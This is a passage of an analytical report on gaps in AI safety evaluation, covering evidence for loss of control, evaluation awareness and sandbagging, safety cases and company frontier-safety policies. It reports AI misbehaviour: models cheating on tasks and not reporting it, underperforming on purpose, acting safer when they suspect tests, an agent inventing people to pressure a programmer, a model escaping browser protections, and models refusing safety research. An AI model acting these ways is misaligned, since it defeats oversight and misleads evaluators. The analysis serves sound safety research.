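The results are on a public website, whose creators warn that it covers the four risks unevenly. Only 10 of 21 volunteers who explored the site said they understood what the scores do not represent. People can easily misread a chemical's IARC group number in the same way.

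Company reports fill some of the gaps in the general benchmarks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, listed AI self-improvement as one of three areas to track, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Some newer reports also examine whether the tests are realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use.

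But outsiders can't easily check these reports. Emmerson and colleagues note that companies usually decide internally which benchmarks to include and how to combine the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), adds that developers keep much of what they learn from internal tests private. If a company has published nothing about a hazard, outsiders can't tell whether it tested for that hazard, much as officials in West Virginia couldn't tell what the manufacturer of MCHM had tested.

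### Evidence about loss of control

Having a test for a hazard is no guarantee that the results are convincing. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the authors rated each study on three questions:

- Does it measure the property it claims to measure?
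- Does it cover the whole property?
- Would the results hold outside the experiment?

A study that failed badly on any question counted as "speculative". One that mostly raised cautions made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its findings. A rating of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" required good marks on at least two questions.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Self-replication was rated speculative because the only two studies had opposite results. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible.

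"Weakly plausible" means that there is some evidence for the property but it has serious flaws. The term is easy to misread as "unlikely". Suppose that experts initially give one property a 50% probability and another a 1% probability, and that a weak study of each comes back positive. Each study had a 60% chance of a positive result if the property is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. The probabilities rise to 60% and about 1.5%. Both properties could be rated weakly plausible, although the first is about forty times as likely as the second.

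None of the 19 studies got a good mark on the third question, and better evidence may be impossible to gather responsibly for the most dangerous properties. To show beyond doubt that a model can spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove it, researchers would have to let it try on computers they don't control. Similarly, toxicologists can't deliberately give people a suspected carcinogen, so they test it on rats. If a regulator insisted on fully realistic evidence of self-replication before acting, that evidence would probably first come from an accident.

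The evidence behind the ratings probably also over-represents striking positive results, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, and it covers only models available up to mid-2025. The rating for situational awareness was the least stable of the eight. Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring "weakly plausible". This rating also looks out of date, at least on whether a model can recognise a test, which is the part that matters most to testers.

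### Why a clean result can have low power

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and how they behave in real use. They conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder and that tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

One cause is weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's full ability. Testers may use poor prompts, allow too few attempts or withhold useful tools. Bengio and colleagues note that the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, depend on the team's instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. A model may also deliberately underperform. Researchers call this sandbagging and have observed it in experiments.

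*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of weak elicitation. The researchers showed models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance with another. A tester who used those questions on the second model would have concluded that it couldn't recognise tests.

With better questions, all twelve models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

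A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark for models that control robots, and it includes tasks with physical hazards. In its results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs in which its written reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% of the others. The measured rate would be 36% if this suspicion appeared in a fifth of runs, but 24% if it appeared in all of them, which would understate the rate by 15 percentage points.

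That comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because the most obvious hazards might have made the model both more suspicious and more careful. Nor does recognising a test always prevent unsafe behaviour. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct response, then poured the liquid anyway. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites stronger evidence from tests for covert misbehaviour, in which models could misbehave less when they reasoned openly about being tested and more when researchers suppressed this reasoning.

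Testers often look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the model mentioned being tested about as often during tests as in ordinary use, except in one set of tests, and warns that not mentioning a test isn't evidence that the model is unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

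Test conditions can also be too unlike real use, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Li, Fung and colleagues found that, among benchmarks of similar risks, the more realistic ones consistently showed more unsafe behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers trained them to sound warm. These models still had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models.

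These problems multiply. Suppose a test would detect a dangerous ability 80% of the time under ideal conditions. If the testers draw out the full ability only half the time, and the model hides it in a quarter of the remaining cases, the test's power falls to 30%. With the same 10% prior and 5% false-positive rate as in the earlier chemical example, a negative result would lower the probability of the hazard to 7.6% instead of 2.3%, although the testers would report the same result in both cases.

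Testing errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI checks whether models cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat, and the models didn't reliably report it when asked. A positive result may therefore reflect a loophole rather than the capability being tested, although a tendency to look for loopholes is also a hazard.

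Better test design can recover some of the power that tests lose when a model recognises them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares ordinary tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with tests that imitate everyday use. The model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested far more often in the ordinary tests than in real traffic. In the simulated use, such signs were at most 2.6 times as common as in real traffic.

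In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. This result is more informative than most clean results because the models could not reliably tell the simulated laboratory from real use. However, two of the Claude models often refused to take part in the research. Refusals give little evidence about whether a model would have sabotaged the task, so there were fewer useful trials than runs.

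### The argument that the gaps matter less

Many hazards may be untested because they are implausible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take catastrophic risk seriously but point out that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has demonstrated. Uuk and colleagues accept that not every imaginable risk deserves resources. They also cite a comparison between research on scheming AI and the ape-language studies of the 1970s. On this view, researchers who expect to find human-like planning may see it in behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

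A zero in a coverage table shows that a set of benchmarks contains no test for a hazard, but not how likely the hazard is. If developers tried to test for every such hazard, they would spend much of their time on remote possibilities, and most of the positive results would be false alarms.

A second argument is that hundreds of millions of people already test these models by using them, at least 700 million a week according to Bengio and colleagues. If a model harmed one in a million of those users each week, 700 people would be harmed, and even if only 1% of them recognised and reported it, there would be about seven reports a week. For harms that users can see, this is a larger trial than any laboratory could run, and it takes place under real conditions. Researchers have also studied real use directly. A review of more than 300,000 interactions in one medical setting found unsafe or ambiguous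 answers from models that had done well on benchmarks.

Both arguments are weaker for hazards that general benchmarks miss. A person who uses a model to plan an attack may leave little evidence, and so may a model that evades oversight. Use also provides no evidence about an unreleased model, and little about an agent whose owner has just given it new permissions.

Judgements of plausibility can go out of date quickly. Before July 2026, many people would probably have thought it far-fetched that an agent in a routine test would invent people to pressure a programmer. A claim that a hazard is implausible is more convincing when it rests on a test of something simpler that the hazard requires. For example, if a model can't set up a server even with good tools and expert prompting, it probably can't copy itself to one and keep running there.

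## Safety cases: asking AI developers to show safety

Most arguments that a frontier model is safe have relied on the model being unable to do something needed to cause harm. The usual way to set out such an argument in full is a safety case, in which the developer must present evidence and explain why it is good enough to justify a decision, such as releasing the model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety traditionally meant following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases later spread to offshore oil, railways, military aircraft and self-driving cars. In nuclear power and some other industries,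 a regulator must approve a safety case before a company can build or run a plant.

REACH requires specific tests, so it is closer to the older approach. In a safety case, the developer chooses the tests and has to convince a reviewer that they are enough. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that this suits frontier AI because developers know more about their models than regulators do, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But approval depends on the reviewer's judgement, so a weak case can be approved. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

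The reviewer is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

- The objectives define "safe enough". In their example, the model must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it.
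- The evidence supports those claims. It can include test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer trained the model.
- The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model, which safeguards are running and how long the case remains valid.

The choice of objectives and scope can leave many hazards out of a safety case. An excellent safety case about mass deaths might not cover how growing up with a chatbot companion affects a child. That is reasonable as long as nobody later describes the model simply as "safe".

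Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four categories. An inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that measures outside the model would prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends. A deference argument is that AI advisers, which people have good reason to trust, judge the model safe.

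Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as models become more capable. The later ones depend on unfinished research. For example, trustworthiness is hard to establish because a model may behave dangerously only on rare inputs. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers such behavior. Testers who try 100,000 random prompts have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a billion prompts from users would trigger it about 1,000 times.

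### An inability argument, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to release a small model and argue that it can't help an unskilled person shut down a hospital's computer network. The developer aims to show that there is less than a 1% chance that the model has this ability. The example is invented, but its steps follow Clymer and colleagues' outline, and its safety margin is based on one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

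A red team lists the routes an attacker might take, such as tricking staff into revealing passwords, using a known software flaw that the hospital hasn't fixed, or tampering with a supplier's software. Any route the team doesn't think of will go untested. A list written before UK AISI's July 2026 incident, for example, would probably not have included agents that create fake identities. Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team is unlikely to find every strategy, and ask only that it be "sufficiently competitive" with the attackers.

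**The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real harm.** It can't attack a real hospital, for example, so it builds a copy of a hospital network and asks the model to break in using a known flaw. The model's failure is reassuring only if a real attack requires the same skill. A model that can't write its own attack program but can teach a beginner to use an existing one will fail the task and still be dangerous.

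Clymer and colleagues want testers to first train the model on human demonstrations of the task being tested. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. Testers can also use a version without safety training, which gives them an advantage over ordinary users. They may still miss a hazard on their list if they get less out of the model than an attacker would, or if the model deliberately underperforms.

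A safety case needs a margin for improvements after release, because users will find better prompts and tools. Suppose the model completes 20% of the tasks, and experts think it would become dangerous at 50%. If a year of improvements adds the 15 points the developer expects, the model will reach 35% and stay below the threshold. A new tool that added 35 points would take it over the threshold. Under Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer must write a new safety case once improvements exceed the margin, so somebody has to keep measuring them.

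The developer can conclude that, under the stated conditions, the model probably can't cause the harm by the listed routes, but the objective covers every route.

The difference can be large. Suppose the prior probability is 8% that the model could cause the harm by a listed route and 2% that it could do so only by an unlisted one. Tests of the listed routes have a false-positive rate of 5% and give no information about the unlisted ones. The table shows the probabilities after the model passes.

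| Tests and list | Listed route | Unlisted route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 80% power | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 100% power | 0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 80% power, longer list | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 100% power, longer list | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Even perfect tests leave a 2.2% probability of harm, more than twice the limit. In the last two rows, the red team has extended its list, so the starting probability is 0.5% for an unlisted route and 9.5% for a listed one. The developer stays within the limit only with both the longer list and perfect tests. A company that spends its whole budget on improving existing tests can therefore exceed the limit, however good the tests become.

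The table is too pessimistic about weak models, because different attacks often need the same basic skills. If a model can't install a program on another computer even with expert help, it will probably also fail at many attacks that nobody has listed. A test of a shared skill can therefore give evidence about hazards nobody has thought of, which few chemical tests can do.

But the inability argument fails when models have those skills. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's security disclosures, says that tests of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 found a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability, and that Anthropic held the model back from general release. A developer can't honestly make an inability argument about hacking for a model like that, and needs one of the other arguments.

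### Proposals for handling the gaps

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each category of risk and that developers show their risk is below it. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a major threat from misinformation and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A further category covers serious threats to national security that the others don't adequately address.

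Under this approach, uncertainty counts against the developer. If expert estimates of the biological risk range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the developer has not shown that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 and can't go ahead. Under an evidentiary default, the developer could put the model on the market despite the same disagreement.

It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate such a low risk. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 independent trials without a catastrophe, and nobody can run even one. Nuclear engineers must meet similar limits, such as damage to a reactor core less than once in 10,000 years, but they can calculate the risk from the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. An AI model has no such parts, so Wasil and colleagues want regulators to look beyond its answers, at its internal workings and how the developer trained it. They acknowledged in 2024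 that research on internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

The choice of limit also matters. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe while a system is in use, and Buhl and colleagues give 1 in 10 million per year. These are only illustrations, but for a system in use for a year they differ by a factor of 10,000.

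Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, focus on the assumptions behind the tests. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They would require a developer to publish each assumption and a justification for it, unless doing so would help attackers, and have outside experts review them. For an existing model, the main assumptions are:

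- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the stand-in tasks can't do the dangerous ones.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

For models that don't exist yet, there are seven more. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop before the dangerous ability emerges.

In the hospital example, the developer would have to write "we have considered every relevant route" and defend it. This requirement would make it harder for readers to mistake a list of tests for a list of hazards, though it wouldn't reveal the missing routes.

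Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for deliberate misuse, where the red team only has to think of what human attackers would. They are much more doubtful about models that act on their own, because a model might notice ways to cause harm that no person would. They also want regulators to halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They believe nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so their rule would probably stop most frontier development. People who think the risk is small will see this as a serious defect, though others may see it as the purpose of the rule.

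Another approach is to accept that the first list of hazards will be incomplete and plan to extend it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety cases assume engineers can list a system's hazards from its design. AI developers instead discover what a model can do after training it. Lee and colleagues propose reusable patterns of argument, including one for "discovery-driven" evaluation, in which developers keep testing the model for new abilities and new ways it can fail, and change what the safety case covers based on what they find.

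A record of these discoveries could also show how incomplete the list is. If red-teamers found a new kind of hazard in 12 of their last 60 sessions, many more probably remain. If they found none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the chance of finding one in the next session. But this bound applies only to similar searchers making a similar effort. Even if the chance were only 1 in 10,000 per session, a million users who each put in as much effort as one red-team session would make about 100 discoveries.

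### What developers have published

Anthropic's risk reports may be the closest thing to a real safety case for a frontier model. The first, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The commentary *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* described it as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. The report was a trial run, because Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which it would have relied on such a report under its own policy.

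METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions its assessment would depend on (METR, 2025). This resembles Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, except that METR could not publish the answers at the time, so the public could not check them.

In a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic assessed eight pathways to harm, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in code and poisoned training data for future models. These eight take up about ten pages, and a section called "Other pathways" then takes up about one. Readers can at least see from this section that the list may be incomplete.

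A catch-all section is more convincing if tests of widely shared skills support it. Anthropic argued this way in its broader *Risk Report: February 2026*. One of the report's main claims was that Anthropic's models had limited ability to reason without revealing their reasoning and to carry out long software tasks. The report also considered whether models could have distorted this assessment by deliberately underperforming.

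Outside reviewers can find gaps in the list of hazards itself. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about the broader report, found that the argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. Better tests for full automation might not have revealed this gap.

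Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), it covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but these are not the only risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also disclosed running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters off. A safety case that assumed the filters were always on would not have applied to those exchanges.

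The August report is fairly open about missing evidence. The commentary on its security disclosures describes an incident in which permissions were bypassed. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confirm one of its conclusions about the incident because it had no monitoring record. It also downgraded its own February safety verdict. Its willingness to revise the verdict is a good sign, but readers in February were given a more reassuring one than Anthropic later thought justified.

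### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work. A Ministry of Defence team finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

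According to the executive summary reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, H73, was both, but BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable" on what Haddon-Cave considered a plainly inadequate basis, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

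H73 was already on the list, so a longer list would not have helped. BAE Systems had identified the hazard but not properly assessed it, and the ministry's rating then made it look as if someone had assessed it and found it acceptable. A reader of an AI safety case should therefore check both whether the list is complete and what happened to each item on it.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those flights were evidence, but they didn't all resemble the later flights. The aircraft were getting older, the air force was using them more heavily, and BAE Systems' predecessor had modified them for refuelling in the air. There were also warnings, including a section of hot-air ducting that burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

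Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, still called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted them to be shorter, and he wanted operators to help write them instead of leaving them to outside consultants. None of the air base's staff had helped with the Nimrod case, and very few knew it existed. He also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence, among others, considered and rejected risk cases.

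Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not supplement them. That is a fair point about the history, but the suggestion still seems useful because someone whose job is to argue that a model is dangerous has a reason to look for hazards its developer left out.

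### Testing for safety or designing for it

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases mainly for treating a system as safe because the developer can't find problems when it is ready to release. They contrast this with aviation, where safety comes from careful engineering decisions throughout the design as well as from successful tests. In their view, a safety case should begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Developers should try to remove each hazard, reduce whatever they can't remove, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

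Bayes' rule supports including evidence about a system's design in a safety case. Suppose an AI developer removed dangerous biological material from the training data, and this lowered the prior for a biological hazard from 10% to 3%. A clean result from a test as good as the one in the chemical example would then lower the probability to 0.6%, compared with 2.3% if the material had not been removed. Evidence about design is especially valuable when tests are weak, and design choices like this one may also reduce hazards that nobody has listed.

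One reply is that Buhl and colleagues already recommend starting a safety case during development and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion brief. A more serious difficulty is that AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities the way engineers design a wing. They therefore often have no design evidence comparable to an engineer's calculations. Feakins and colleagues are right that AI developers should produce more design evidence, but for now much of the safety argument will have to depend on tests.

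### Whether safety cases distort judgement

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of defending a model. He thinks the pressure to defend it is worse if everyone expects the company to go ahead even without a good case. He prefers risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and cases where the evidence is too thin to rule out a risk. Outside experts would review these reports.

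A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog doubts that the name would make much difference, since a company that wants to hide a dangerous ability could also leave it out of a risk report. Greenblatt accepts that the pressure to downplay problems would remain. The Nimrod case partly supports his concern, because people who assumed that the aircraft was safe produced a document that confirmed their assumption. But the work was also careless, so it is hard to tell how much the format contributed.

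Greenblatt also considers the objection that risk reports let developers off too easily. Companies can avoid looking for bad news, so there will often be little evidence. People will think a company should go ahead if the public conclusion is "there is no compelling evidence of risk", but that it should stop if the conclusion is "the company can't show that its model is safe".

He agrees that developers *should* have the burden of proof. But he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and he doubts that pointing out the flaws would be enough to make anyone act. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he discusses a much stricter kind of safety case, which might require a company to show that it has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He doesn't expect companies to manage this.

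The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can reject a bad safety case. If a regulator can block a release, as in nuclear power, the developer must meet a real burden of proof. If the company decides for itself, Greenblatt's risk reports seem better, because outsiders can learn more from evidence on both sides than from a one-sided defence. He also suggests including a safety case in the risk report so that reviewers can criticise it.

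### Producing evidence before checking it

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to discuss verifying safety cases. She focuses on loss of control, where there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine its overseers. She argues that AI companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions. She thinks much more concrete evidence is needed.

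Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about possible dangers and looking for ways to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists could judge it for themselves and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She acknowledges practical limits. METR's 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has an appendix on its methods but doesn't include the investigators' prompts or code.

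Buhl and colleagues partly agree. They advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, but want developers to start writing them now so that the methods improve. Attempting a safety case can also show which evidence is missing. In the hospital example, the developer would discover that it had no good reason to believe its list of routes was complete.

Cotra's approach has an advantage in finding hazards that nobody has listed. An investigator who is free to ask new questions has at least some chance of noticing what the developer left out, while an auditor who checks each claim in a safety case may confirm them all and still miss it.

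## What AI companies and laws do when evaluations are missing

A company policy or law sets a default when it determines what happens to an AI model that nobody has evaluated for a particular hazard. The table shows how the main rules of late 2026 treat such models. It separates duties to test, duties to disclose and powers to stop a release because a rule can contain one without the others.

| Rule | May a company release a model without an evaluation? | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Who can stop a release |
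|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, if Anthropic can justify the risk | Mostly at its discretion | Yes, in risk reports | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework | No for three kinds of hazard, yes for others | Yes, for those three | Partial | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No for listed hazards, yes for others | Yes, for listed hazards | Partial | Google |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No, but the company needs no prior approval | Yes | Yes, mainly to the AI Office | The AI Office, usually after release |
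| California's SB 53 | Yes, unless the company's own framework forbids it | Only what the company's framework promises | Yes | Nobody, though the state can impose fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Yes | Nobody, though the state can impose fines |
| US voluntary framework | Yes | No | No | Nobody |
| US export controls | Yes, until the government objects | No | No | The Commerce Department |

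### "Cannot rule out" triggers

The three company policies are voluntary, but in 2025 two of them led to something close to a precautionary default. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that a new model was well below certain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed them.

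One threshold was whether a model could seriously help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic's report on the model's tests and safeguards) describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 would add significant risk.

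The result was below both figures, but each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If the true averages were 70% and 20%, the ratio would be 3.5. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the capability, and in May 2025 it released Opus 4 with filters against weapons-related answers and better protection against theft of the weights. It said it had not established that the model needed these measures. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.7, and Anthropic released it with ordinary safeguards.

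Under a trigger like this, a weak test may not let a company avoid adding safeguards. Suppose the prior probability of a dangerous capability is 10%, and the company must add safeguards unless it can bring the probability below 5%. A negative result from a test with 80% power lowers the probability to 2.3%, so the company can skip the safeguards. With 30% power, the probability is still 7.6%, so the company must add them, as it would without a test. If safeguards were required only once the capability was more likely than not, the company could skip them after either negative result or without testing at all.

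About 12 in 13 of the models that pass the weaker test would get safeguards they don't need. These false alarms are easy to accept when the safeguards are filters that occasionally block a biology student, but much harder to accept when the safeguards mean halting development.

OpenAI took a similar approach to biology. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the "High" level of biological capability in its Preparedness Framework, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. By December, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was planning as though each new model could also reach the High level in hacking.

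The most demanding use of such a trigger so far came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests on an unfinished model, Astra, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A model reaches Critical, the level above High, if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent.

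Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. In one assessment, the model had broken out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, it would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model with weaker controls.

These triggers still depend on some initial evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had each looked for a capability and got worrying or ambiguous results, so they could not rule it out. If a company never looks for a hazard, a "cannot rule out" rule helps only if it covers that hazard and somebody notices that the evidence is missing.

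### What has replaced the 2025 rules

Anthropic has largely given up its automatic trigger for pausing development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, dropped the commitment to do so regardless of what competitors did.

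Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) published a note on a threshold for automating AI research. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage without waiting to find that the model had crossed the threshold.

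In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty with biology. Quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but didn't show that it was high. Longer studies took so long that newer models had overtaken the ones being studied. Anthropic also thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own duties, which are mainly to publish safety goals and risk reports. The reports are supposed to quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic can estimate a risk without a test, so a missing evaluation no longer triggers a fixed response. Readers can see and dispute the estimate, and Anthropic says it remains free to pause.

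One reasonable argument for the change is that a rule treating every doubt as a crossed threshold stops being informative once every new model raises doubt. But the old rule gave Anthropic a reason to develop better tests, because it had to accept the consequences of an ambiguous result. The new rule lets it describe the ambiguity in a report and go ahead.

Companies that promise evaluations can still fall short, as Anthropic did in 2024. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some of the tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as allowing several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed tests.

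OpenAI has kept its thresholds but changed what happens when a model crosses them. The first version of its framework (2023) ruled out releasing any model that still posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the release of a model that reaches the High threshold if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development.

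Even a confirmed hazard at the highest level, Critical, leads to a judgement about safeguards rather than an automatic ban. Axios described Critical in December 2025 as the level at which models are unsafe to release. In September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released it as GPT-6 Astra, two days after announcing that it was Critical.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says the 2025 version is better than the old one but objects that it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework's word "sufficiently" could mean 60% sure or 99.9% sure. OpenAI must evaluate covered models in the three areas the framework tracks, so skipping the hacking tests on a model like Astra would break its own rules, but the company's leadership decides whether the results are good enough.

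Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from a list of capability levels that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must approve a safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), of Google DeepMind, described the previous version's requirement more narrowly, as applying to models that had reached a relevant level. On that reading, if Google didn't test a model for a listed hazard, it would break its promise to test, but nobody would know whether the model needed a safety case.

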